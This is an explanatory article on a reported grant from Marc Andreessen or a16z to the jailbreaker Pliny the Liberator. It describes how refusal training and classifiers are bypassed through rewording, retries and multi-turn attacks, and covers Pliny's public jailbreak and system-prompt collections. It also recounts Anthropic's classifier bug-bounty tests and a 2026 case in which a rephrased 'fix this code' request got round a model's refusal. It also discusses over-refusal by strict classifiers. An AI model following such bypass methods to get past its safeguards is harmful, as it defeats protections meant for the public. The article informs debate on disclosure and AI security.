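# Marc Andreessen's reported grant to the AI jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator

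## Who Pliny is and what a jailbreaker does

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous hacker who gets new AI models to produce what their developers trained them to refuse. People in the field call an input that does this a jailbreak. Pliny posts jailbreaks on X as @elder_plinius, usually very soon after a model comes out, and TIME (2025) put Pliny on its annual list of the most influential people in AI. According to press accounts, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent Pliny an unrestricted grant (money with no required project, deliverable or share of ownership). Andreessen's firm publicly named Pliny as a grant recipient in June 2025.

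As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that popularized the web in 1993. He later co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm invests heavily in AI, and Andreessen is a prominent opponent of restrictions on it, so people may see a gift from him to a jailbreaker as political.

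### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot gets its knowledge and its refusals from separate stages of training. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. The network learns from all of that writing, including chemistry, descriptions of malicious software and other material that a company would rather not hand out. Nobody programs the result line by line, and TIME describes such networks as "essentially grown".

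In a later stage, people or other models grade the network's answers, and training shifts it towards answers that score well. Developers include harmful requests in this stage and reward refusals. The network then strongly tends to decline requests that resemble the training examples, though the underlying knowledge mostly remains in it.

Developers then add more safeguards. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation and that users normally don't see. A classifier is a separate model that screens prompts and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. "Guardrails" is the usual word for all of these measures, including the refusal training.

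A reworded request can still get through, because refusal training works from examples and there are far more ways to phrase a request than any set of examples can cover. The first stage of training taught the model to handle a huge range of languages, formats and styles, but the refusal stage covered a narrower range. So the model may be able to follow an oddly phrased request that resembles nothing it was trained to refuse. Training also rewards both refusing harmful requests and following instructions closely, and a clever prompt can bring the two into conflict.

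A jailbreak's success also depends on chance, because chatbots pick their words partly at random. The same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. If a prompt works one time in five, someone who tries it five times has about a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny said that people sometimes reported that a prompt had stopped working, and that "a few retries or a couple of word changes" got it working again.

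Classifiers make jailbreaking harder because a prompt that works on the chatbot must also get past a second model with different training. Pliny's ranking from May 2024 is consistent with this. Pliny listed DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot, whose strict filters wiped the whole conversation, among the hardest systems, along with models that accept only limited kinds of input, such as voice. Google's gemini-pro, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o were among the easiest.

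Strict classifiers also block harmless requests. On a technology podcast on 10 December 2025, Pliny described a chemistry professor who runs a nonprofit building AI research agents (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, 2025). Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had become useless to the professor because its classifier kept refusing harmless work, so Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information. This is Pliny's account, but the industry accepts that false alarms happen. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior in 2025, told TIME that a pre-release ChatGPT once refused to rewrite a simple post for her "no matter how you ask", and that the experience "radicalized" her. Loosening a classifier reduces such refusals but lets more disguised harmful requests through.

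Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a December 2025 podcast with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, distinguishes "hard" jailbreaks, which use a single input, from "soft" ones, which build up over several turns of conversation. Jailbreakers most want a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's guardrails for many kinds of forbidden request, and Pliny is known mainly for these.

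Pliny likes to test a jailbreak by asking for a drug recipe. All the big developers forbid these, and Pliny claims to have seen enough of them to recognise a real one quickly. A screenshot of a chatbot answering a forbidden question shows that the refusal failed, but it takes separate checking to establish whether the answer is correct or would help anyone who couldn't already find it.

### Pliny's public work

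OpenAI launched GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat reported that at 2:29 that afternoon, Pliny posted a short text prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT to get round the new model's restrictions. The article lists fairly tame uses for the prompt: explicit song lyrics and an attempt at a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. Earlier jailbreaks had produced more harmful output, including instructions for making methamphetamine.

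Pliny claims to have kept up the pace. Asked in December 2025 whether any AI had held out, Pliny answered "Not yet" and told the podcast TWiT that it had been "day one every time". The episode page for TWiT's *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025) makes the milder claim that models fall "within days", while TIME wrote "mere hours after release". The perfect record is Pliny's own claim, but the individual jailbreaks are easier to check than most such claims because Pliny posts them publicly with dates.

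It is less clear how long a given jailbreak lasts. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt, but Pliny said in the same interview that no company had ever fully patched a jailbreak. Both can be true if the exact wording stops working but a slight variant still works. By late 2025, Pliny was saying that a few companies had apparently trained their models on synthetic data modelled on Pliny's inputs and outputs, which made those models harder to break in a single message. Pliny added that a few more steps in the conversation were usually enough to break them, and that some techniques still worked a year after publication.

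Pliny keeps the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in a public collection called L1B3RT4S ("libertas", Latin for freedom, in hackers' spelling). It has entries for the major developers' models. A companion collection, CL4R1T4S, holds system prompts that Pliny and others have extracted from commercial chatbots. Companies rarely confirm that such an extract is genuine, so Pliny checks whether several fresh conversations yield the same text. If they do, the text is probably genuine. Pliny argues that a billion people now rely on these systems for their thinking and ought to have "an ingredient list".

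Members of the BASI PROMPT1NG community swap and test jailbreaks on a server on Discord, a group-chat platform. Pliny says it began with a handful of Twitter friends who dared one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs, chatbots that users can build inside ChatGPT. It seems more likely that the server started after May 2023, the date VentureBeat gives in its interview with Pliny. In the same interview, Pliny said the jailbreaking itself began about nine months before May 2024, so around August 2023, and OpenAI only introduced custom GPTs that November.

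The figures for its size don't agree either. In December 2025 Latent Space gave the server 40,000 members. On TWiT that same month the host, Leo Laporte, first said almost 50,000, then corrected himself to more than 100,000 members, with about 50,000 online at that moment. These figures support only a rough estimate of tens of thousands. For comparison, Pliny had over 100,000 followers on X in September 2025, according to TIME. A far smaller group, BT6, does more selective work. It has 28 members, admitted in two cohorts after vetting for skill and integrity, and it presents itself as a white-hat collective, meaning hackers who look for weaknesses to get them fixed.

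Pliny claims to have had no technical background before becoming interested in writing prompts around the time of GPT-4's release in early 2023. Laporte doubted this after Pliny had left the show, because Pliny's vocabulary sounded to him like an experienced hacker's. The jailbreaks don't settle the question, since they consist of ordinary text. Pliny attributes them to intuition and a lot of trial and error.

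### Bans and contracts

According to the usual story, OpenAI banned Pliny's account, later reinstated it, and at some point paid Pliny for short-term contract work. In interviews, Pliny has given the same outline without naming the company.

In May 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat of having "never been banned from any of the providers", despite plenty of warnings. By December 2025 Pliny seems to have told TWiT that bans had come "pretty quickly a few times", though the machine-made transcript garbles the sentence. If both statements are accurate, any ban by OpenAI fell between those two dates. Neither interview names OpenAI as the company responsible or mentions a reinstatement, although Pliny did say that most developers had come to see the jailbreaks as free data.

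A ban would hardly be surprising. OpenAI says on its help pages that it deactivates accounts for breaking its usage policies or terms of service, and someone whose standard test is to ask for forbidden material often gives it reason to do so.

In 2024 Pliny was living on contract work that included "some red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission. In 2025 Pliny described occasional part-time jobs for various organisations, "sometimes the labs", but declined to go into detail. Pliny's own account therefore supports the claim of paid work for AI developers. Press reports identify OpenAI as one of them, though TIME's printed entry on Pliny doesn't mention this. The claim is plausible, and it would fit Pliny's remark to VentureBeat that the model providers who had been in touch were "quite impressed".

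### What Pliny says it is for

Asked in 2024 why they jailbreak AI models, Pliny first said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Each new jailbreak felt like "a personal victory" over companies with far more money and staff. The pseudonym comes from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius while it was erupting. Pliny admires the naturalist's curiosity and nerve, and also likes the beer named after him.

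Pliny told VentureBeat that guardrails and content filters were "relatively fruitless endeavors", and hoped that jailbreaks would convince people of this. Jailbreaks also unlock things that Pliny considers plainly good, such as humour and medical or financial analysis. Pliny thinks that removing the "chains" would lower the odds of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI. Pliny therefore seems to mean "liberate", the word TIME quotes for what Pliny does to models, at least half literally.

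By the end of 2025, Pliny's emphasis had moved towards who gets to decide what is acceptable. "I think information wants to be free," Pliny told TWiT, allowing for a few unspecified exceptions. Pliny thought companies that act as "arbiters of that which is acceptable" were on a slippery slope. A few months earlier, Jang, then in charge of ChatGPT's behaviour, had used the same word, telling TIME that staff at AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people can create. The two were not very far apart on the principle, but Jang would stop where a user's goal causes harm or infringes on other people's freedom, while Pliny would rather deal with harm elsewhere.

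Pliny calls this approach "danger research". It means exploring what models can do, including the dark parts, as fast as possible, and then putting the safeguards in the physical world. Pliny's example is reducing methamphetamine by restricting sales of pseudoephedrine, as governments already do. The exploring can be unpleasant. Pliny described a voice model that kept saying it was trapped and wanted its listener to feel its pain, and said that such sessions "do stick with you a little bit".

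These explanations met very little resistance. The TWiT hosts called the work a public service while Pliny was still on the call, and Laporte said he would hire Pliny at once. Nobody pressed the obvious question of how posting working jailbreaks where anyone can copy them fits with a promise to protect the public. Pliny does claim to have made "plenty of responsible disclosures", meaning reports that give a developer time to fix a problem before it is published. Pliny also identifies as a white hat who will "serve the people first", but conceded that the labs might sometimes see a grey hat.

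Pliny takes paid work from AI companies, but sat out a $30,000 bounty that Anthropic offered for breaking its defences. According to Latent Space, Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly over software bugs and changes to what counted as success in the contest, and partly over Pliny's demand that Anthropic make the resulting data public. BT6 likewise turns down work whose data it can't publish.

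## What the record shows about the grant

The firmest evidence that Pliny received any money comes from Andreessen's firm, a16z, which named Pliny among the recipients of its third batch of Open Source AI Grants on 26 June 2025. In the announcement, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) described the programme as "grant funding (not an investment)" for hackers, researchers and small teams who support AI development outside the major labs. They described Pliny's work as "researching AI system boundaries and prompt engineering techniques". The post doesn't contain the word "jailbreak" or Andreessen's name.

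Press accounts instead say that Andreessen himself gave the money and that the grant was unrestricted, and they usually date it to 2024. Both versions could be true if Pliny received two payments. They could also describe a single payment, or either version could be wrong.

### The firm's grant programme

The June 2025 list has eight entries covering eleven people. Five are for fairly conventional work. SGLang is software for running language models at large scale, Ostris makes tools for training image generators on consumer hardware, and Open WebUI lets people run AI offline on their own machines. SWE-Bench tests models on real software problems from GitHub, and ARC Prize tests their reasoning. The other three are Pliny; Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who explores AI consciousness and creativity; and Andy Ayrey, who runs a chatbot account called Truth Terminal. Radovanovic and Bornstein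 grouped these three as experimenters whose work often reveals "unexpected capabilities". They presented Pliny as an explorer of what models can do and did not mention AI companies' security.

The post doesn't give the grant amounts or payment dates, explain how a16z chose the recipients, or call the grants unrestricted. The best guide to the terms is the post that launched the programme on 30 August 2023, *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*. In it, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) promised "grant funding (not an investment or SAFE note)". A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor pays a start-up now and gets shares later. They said recipients could keep working "without the pressure to generate financial returns".

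So a16z took no stake in the recipients' work. The promise that they could continue their existing work suggests that they didn't have to take on a new project. It's less clear whether they had to report back to the firm or keep their work open source. A reporter could fairly have used "unrestricted" as their own summary of these terms.

Pliny fit the open-source programme fairly well, even though many of the jailbreaks target closed commercial models. The launch post's examples of useful work included "removing censorship from LLM outputs" and "researching LLM security issues" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of network behind a chatbot). Pliny also publishes the prompts for anyone to use. The programme's financial rationale applies less well. Bornstein and Radovanovic argued that independent developers needed help partly because even adapting an existing model takes a lot of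 computing power. Pliny mostly types text into other companies' products, so a grant would mainly pay for Pliny's time.

A 2024 date for the grant is hard to match to the programme, because a16z announced no batch that year. *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) presented the second batch on 13 December 2023 and concentrated on tools for language models and on visual AI. The third batch came more than 18 months later. The firm could still have paid Pliny in 2024 and not listed the grant until the following summer.

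### Andreessen's name in the press

Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, wrote in a 2026 explainer that Andreessen had sent Pliny an unrestricted grant. A post on a personal blog, *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, says Andreessen "handed him an unrestricted grant after observing his work". Neither piece gives a date, sum or source for the grant. The blogger may have inferred that Andreessen observed Pliny's work first, since few people would fund a jailbreaker without doing so.

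The accounts from Decrypt and the blogger probably aren't independent. Both call the grant unrestricted and mention it alongside Pliny's short-term contract work. It's more likely that one copied the other, or that both drew on an earlier piece, than that two people researching Pliny separately settled on the same two facts and the same adjective.

TIME is a plausible source for the claim about the grant, though the evidence for this is thin. The blogger quotes TIME's write-up of Pliny in the sentence before the one about the grant. The web version of the list, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025), links to individual profiles by the magazine's reporters, which could include such a detail. The entry on Pliny in TIME's print issue of 8 September 2025 doesn't mention a grant, but it is so short that the omission is only weak evidence against TIME as the source.

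Whoever first reported the grant and the contract work for AI companies together probably had a source besides a16z's list, which doesn't mention the contract work. Someone who had talked to Pliny could have supplied both facts. That possibility is the main reason to take the press version seriously rather than treat it as a garbled copy of the firm's announcement.

However, Decrypt and the blogger wrote after June 2025, when a16z's list was already public, and TIME's coverage came about two months after the announcement. Any of these writers could have learned of the grant from the list and of the contracts from somewhere else. A report of the gift from before 26 June 2025 would be much stronger evidence of a separate payment, because its writer couldn't have got the story from the announcement.

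The blog post says Pliny has done red-teaming contracts "since" the grant, but the blogger probably used the word loosely, so the post doesn't help date the grant. Pliny was already doing some red teaming by May 2024, about nine months after starting to jailbreak. A literal reading would place the grant within those nine months, before the Truth Terminal gift and long before a16z's list.

Pliny's own situation is only weak evidence. In May 2024 Pliny was living on contract work, which makes a large gift before that date somewhat less likely but has no bearing on the rest of the year. The notes to Latent Space's December 2025 podcast describe the future that Pliny and John V want for AI research as "bootstrapped, grassroots, and uncompromising". A bootstrapped start-up is one that has grown without outside investors. However, a16z had named Pliny as a grant recipient six months before the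 podcast, and if the description is compatible with that grant, it's also compatible with a gift from Andreessen.

### The bitcoin for Truth Terminal

Andreessen made a similar gift to a different recipient in July 2024, when he sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, Ayrey's chatbot, which posts on X. That December, a feature in The Information described Ayrey as an artist and web designer whose AI experiments had been "a quirky passion project" until Andreessen "slid into" his life.

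Pliny also played a small part, trying to persuade the bot to hand over the money, which was similar to a jailbreaker's usual work.

The Truth Terminal gift makes a personal gift to Pliny easier to believe, because Andreessen was willing to send his own money to a strange AI experiment he had found online, with no company to invest in. Ayrey's project later received a16z funding as well, in the same June 2025 batch as Pliny. So at least one recipient in that batch had received a gift from Andreessen before the grant from his firm.

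It also makes a mix-up easier to believe. Ayrey and Pliny both attracted attention for experiments with chatbots on X, both appear on a16z's list, and Pliny tried to get the money that Andreessen had given to the bot. Someone retelling this from memory could easily remember that Andreessen gave money to one of them in 2024 and name Pliny as the recipient. The $50,000 is therefore not a reliable estimate of what Pliny received.

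### One payment or two

The simplest explanation of the evidence is that a16z made a single grant, which has been described in two ways. Andreessen is the firm's best-known partner and its name begins with his, so "a grant from Andreessen Horowitz" could easily become "a grant from Marc Andreessen". He may even have suggested Pliny to his colleagues, in which case the press version would be loosely right about where the money came from. Neither Decrypt nor the blogger gives a sum, a date, a description of how the money reached Pliny, or any other detail that would require a second payment.

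The year doesn't quite fit this explanation. Either a16z paid Pliny well before announcing the grant, or someone supplied the wrong date. Both are plausible, but they are guesses.

A personal gift in 2024 followed by the firm's grant in 2025 would fit the press version better. Andreessen's name, the word "unrestricted" and the usual date would all be correct, and Ayrey's case provides a precedent. But this explanation requires an extra payment, and the evidence for that payment is a claim that Decrypt and a blogger repeat without a source. The lack of detail shouldn't count too heavily against it, because Truth Terminal was a public spectacle, while a private transfer to an anonymous hacker could leave very little for reporters to find.

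a16z's own announcement establishes that Pliny received a grant, so confusion with Truth Terminal can't explain the whole story. But it could explain parts of it, especially the year and the idea that Andreessen paid personally. A writer who knew about the firm's grant could have filled in the missing details from the better-known gift to Truth Terminal. That would be consistent with Pliny having received only one payment.

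One grant is therefore somewhat more likely than two, but the evidence is too thin for much confidence. A dated statement from Pliny or Andreessen could settle how many there were, as could a reporter explaining where the word "unrestricted" came from. If Andreessen paid Pliny in bitcoin, the transfer would be on bitcoin's public ledger, but an outsider would need to know Pliny's address to recognise it.

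The size of the grant is unknown, and confirming the number of payments would not reveal it. The date of the firm's payment is also uncertain, because 26 June 2025 is only the day a16z published its list.

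## Whether publishing jailbreaks makes AI safer

A grant to Pliny helps pay for jailbreaks that anyone can copy. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether someone who finds a flaw should publish it immediately or tell the developer first, which is called responsible disclosure. Pliny claims to have done both with jailbreaks but became known for publishing them.

### The case for publishing

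Pliny told Latent Space that AI companies have too few researchers to explore everything their models can do and rely on outsiders more than they realise. The companies partly concede this by paying outsiders to attack their systems.

Published jailbreaks also help defenders. John V said on the same podcast that several AI security start-ups scrape the BASI server to build their products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) names one of Pliny's templates as an example of the universal jailbreaks the classifiers were meant to stop. Pliny later had to modify an old template of this kind to make progress against Anthropic's new defences, because the company had trained heavily against the original. That is fairly good evidence that publication leads to fixes, although the modified version still got through several levels of the test.

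Without public jailbreaks, customers would also depend mostly on developers' own claims about their guardrails. Government institutes now test some models before release, but they do much of that work in private.

An unrestricted grant probably leads to more public jailbreaks than a contract of the same size, because paying clients often want secrecy and a grant makes it easier to turn down secret work. John V said that some companies lost interest in hiring BT6 when it asked to release the data, and that the group sometimes accepts secrecy to get access to the newest technology. Pliny said that grants and donations were welcome and would go "straight to the mission".

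Supporters add that a jailbreak often unlocks very little. Pliny expects any seasoned attacker to switch to another model when one refuses. If an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and alter) will give the same answer, a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot doesn't add much danger.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that defenders benefited more than attackers from two tools that people once feared would mostly help attackers. One was Metasploit, a free kit of ready-made attacks, and the other was fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until it breaks. But Saxe was defending wide access to AI models, and bugs in ordinary software are easier to fix than jailbreaks. A company can usually remove a bug once it knows about it, and customers who install the update are then safe from that attack. A model trained to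 resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slight variant, so publishing a jailbreak exposes the flaw without leading to as complete a fix.

### The case against

The difficult part of jailbreaking is writing the prompt, for which Pliny relies on intuition. Someone who copies a prompt from Pliny's published collection doesn't need that intuition.

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about novices. A novice can't tell whether a chatbot's chemistry is correct, and making a weapon takes many steps, so occasional answers aren't enough. The team illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of several independent steps. In a ten-step process, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak that worked 95% of the time would raise it to about 60%. These figures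 are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry and partial answers may help them, but they show why a reliable, general method is much more worrying than a single embarrassing answer.

Immediate publication also gives the developer no head start. Pliny's GPT-4o prompt was on X the afternoon the model came out. Advocates of publication reply that companies can ignore a private report, but John V gave an example of a public warning that they ignored too. Pliny had posted about the danger of splitting a malicious job among several AI agents so that each part looked innocent, about eleven months before Anthropic reported such an attack. The post showed foresight, but publishing it didn't force a repair. Attackers had the same eleven months to read it, though John V didn't suggest that they learned the method there.

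The argument that attackers can switch models weakens as one model becomes more capable than the rest. A jailbreak for an average chatbot mostly unlocks help that other chatbots already provide, but a jailbreak for the most capable model could unlock help that an attacker can't get anywhere else.

### Anthropic's tests and the argument over the data

Anthropic has tried both closed and open testing on its Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, the company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many examples of each kind, some translated or rewritten as known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on these examples to screen the user's input and another to check the chatbot's answer as it is being written, which can stop the answer partway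 through.

In the closed test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Over two months they spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, mainly for partial successes.

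However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a less restrictive version and tested it with automatically generated attacks. According to Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. This version was much more practical, but a fixed set of automated attacks is a weaker test than people who can invent new ones.

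Anthropic then let the public try from 3 to 10 February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Participants in the open contest found a universal jailbreak after those in the closed one had failed to, which gives some support to the view that outsiders catch what a selected group misses. But the comparison is imperfect because the closed test used a prototype that refused far more often, and the public contest gave attackers quick feedback from an automated grader.

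Pliny took part at first and reached about the fourth level. By Pliny's account, the interface then stopped showing new questions, and the grader kept accepting the same earlier answer until the end. Anthropic acknowledged a bug, said its servers showed no winner, and sent Pliny back to the start. Pliny asked what participants would get for their work and whether Anthropic would publish the data. The company instead announced two prizes, $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Pliny refused to continue without open data.

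Pliny also complained that the grader made many mistakes. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but that a rerun would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions. A host of Latent Space felt that Anthropic had unfairly changed its requirements by wanting the same jailbreak for all eight levels. That criticism seems wrong, since Sharma and colleagues had already defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. Pliny reasonably replied to the host that "one jailbreak" is hard to define when the questions differ and each attack takes several turns.

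After the contest, Anthropic published the results, the winners' names and the main types of successful attack. It didn't release the conversations, which numbered more than 300,000. Other developers could have used them to train defences, and researchers could have checked the company's conclusions. But the release would also have included attacks that succeeded in getting answers about chemical weapons. Delaying the release and removing the dangerous answers would have addressed much of both sides' concern, and Pliny told Latent Space that a delay would be acceptable.

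HackAPrompt 2.0, a public prompt-hacking competition, promised open results. Pliny helped create a track on the sole condition that the organisers publish the data, and says they did. So open data can attract skilled people who refuse to work for a closed contest. It would take further study to show that developers used the results to make their models harder to break.

Anthropic has continued to rely on selected testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system with classifiers that evaluate a question and its answer together, and probes that read the chatbot's internal activity. HackerOne's testers, the research group FAR.AI, and government institutes in Britain and the United States attacked the system.

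Such defences make attacks harder, but the underlying weakness remains. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models distinguish their own instructions from a user's text. The models relied heavily on writing style, which an attacker can imitate. When the researchers changed the style of their attacks but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers expect defence to remain "whack-a-mole" until models can properly tell the two kinds of text apart.

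### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same powerful model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stricter classifiers. When someone asks Fable about a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, the system passes the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

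Pliny soon claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable using several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives, along with what Pliny said was the model's system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

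The disagreement is partly about the word "jailbreak". It usually means getting past a model's refusal, and Anthropic conceded that almost all language models have this weakness. Anthropic used a stricter test, under which the attack had to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable in the usual sense, but the evidence that he met Anthropic's test is weak. The answers that Anthropic attributed to another model may have come from Opus 4.8 after the system forwarded the request to it. Only Anthropic has the logs that could confirm this.

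Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", and a reader's comment below the post credited Pliny. By then, Fable had been offline for more than a week because of a different jailbreak.

### The export control

The jailbreak that led the US government to act came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Neither Axios nor Anthropic connects the government's decision with Pliny.

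Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable or Mythos, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison, whose script tested the connection every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

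Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had given code with known or planted flaws to Fable, which refused to review it for security problems but produced repairs when they simply asked it to fix the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

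Moussouris objected that defenders need this ability. A model can't repair a flaw without finding it, so removing the ability would make the model worse at protecting software. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws. Moussouris accepted that the ability had two uses but thought its value to defenders outweighed the risk. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

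Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding "narrow" and "non-universal". The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic was making much the same argument as Pliny, that a jailbreak matters little if other models can do the same task.

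An administration official disagreed, telling Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the control by fixing the problem or pausing access. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive and told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic".

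Moussouris has the stronger case on the technical evidence, though her description understated one detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one instance Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with the code can repeat this kind of test.

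The government let selected US organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted this problem, and she called the new guardrails "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

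The episode complicates the usual case for responsible disclosure. Amazon kept its method out of public view, yet its report led to a more drastic result than any prompt Pliny had posted. It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic. In ordinary software security, a researcher whose private report doesn't lead to a fix can threaten to publish it. Amazon instead took its report to the government, which could cut off all users' access to the product.

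Anthropic has since opened a private reporting channel for jailbreaks of Fable and begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much new ability a jailbreak provides, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to find, and a prompt that is ready to paste is also easier to turn into an attack. That may not matter much if the jailbreak unlocks nothing beyond what weaker models offer. A public, universal jailbreak for a model with unique abilities would score high on all four measures.

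### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny posted on X about having a universal jailbreak but withheld the method for a disclosure period, saying this was to avoid "more model bans".

This was a clear departure from the GPT-4o release two years earlier, but not a complete reversal. Pliny had already claimed to make private disclosures, and had told Latent Space in 2025 that contest data could come out after a delay. The July post applied the same idea to a universal jailbreak.

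Responsible disclosure is normally meant to protect people from attackers while the developer fixes the flaw, but Pliny wanted to protect access to the models. This fits a long-standing belief that people should be free to use them. After June, a jailbreaker had reason to fear that a dramatic public jailbreak would lead the government to take a model away from everyone.

If other jailbreakers reason the same way, the threat of bans could make delayed publication normal even among people who think guardrails are useless. One post is weak evidence for such a change, and a norm based on fear of bans may end if the bans do. Delay also has a downside for the public, because outsiders can't check a jailbreak until its finder publishes it.

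## Whether the grant expressed a16z's stance against AI restrictions

Andreessen and his firm have campaigned since 2023 against legal restrictions on AI developers, whereas Pliny's jailbreaks get round the refusals that developers build into their own products. Someone could consistently oppose regulation of OpenAI and be happy for OpenAI to refuse requests for drug recipes, so the fact that Pliny defeats refusals isn't enough to show that the grant was part of the campaign.

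### Andreessen and a16z on laws

Andreessen set out his position in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that a16z published on its website in June 2023. He rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, or worsen inequality, but accepts that it will help bad people do bad things.

Andreessen argues that AI is just "math and code" and that anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, so a ban would require something like a world government watching every computer. To deal with misuse, he would instead rely on existing laws, since hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and ban any new bad use that someone identifies. He also wants defenders to use AI themselves. For example, he suggests countering fake videos with systems that let people verify real ones by cryptographic signature.

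The argument is weakest for the worst crimes, such as a biological attack, because prosecution comes too late and a lot depends on the defensive work. The humanities professor Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, asked who would do that work if the government is supposed to stay out of AI. In his closing plan, Andreessen does propose that governments work with private companies on defence, but he opposes rules that would protect large AI companies from competition and calls for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

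Andreessen also objects to AI laws because of who gains from them. He borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which sincere reformers won Prohibition and criminals profited by selling illegal alcohol. In his version, the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of big AI companies, who would like rules that keep out start-ups. He later described a meeting at which senior Biden officials supposedly told him that AI would be left to "two or three large companies" under direct government control. Mind Matters quotes this account, which comes only from Andreessen.

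a16z has put these views into practice. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. a16z opposed the bill as a threat to start-ups and open-source developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

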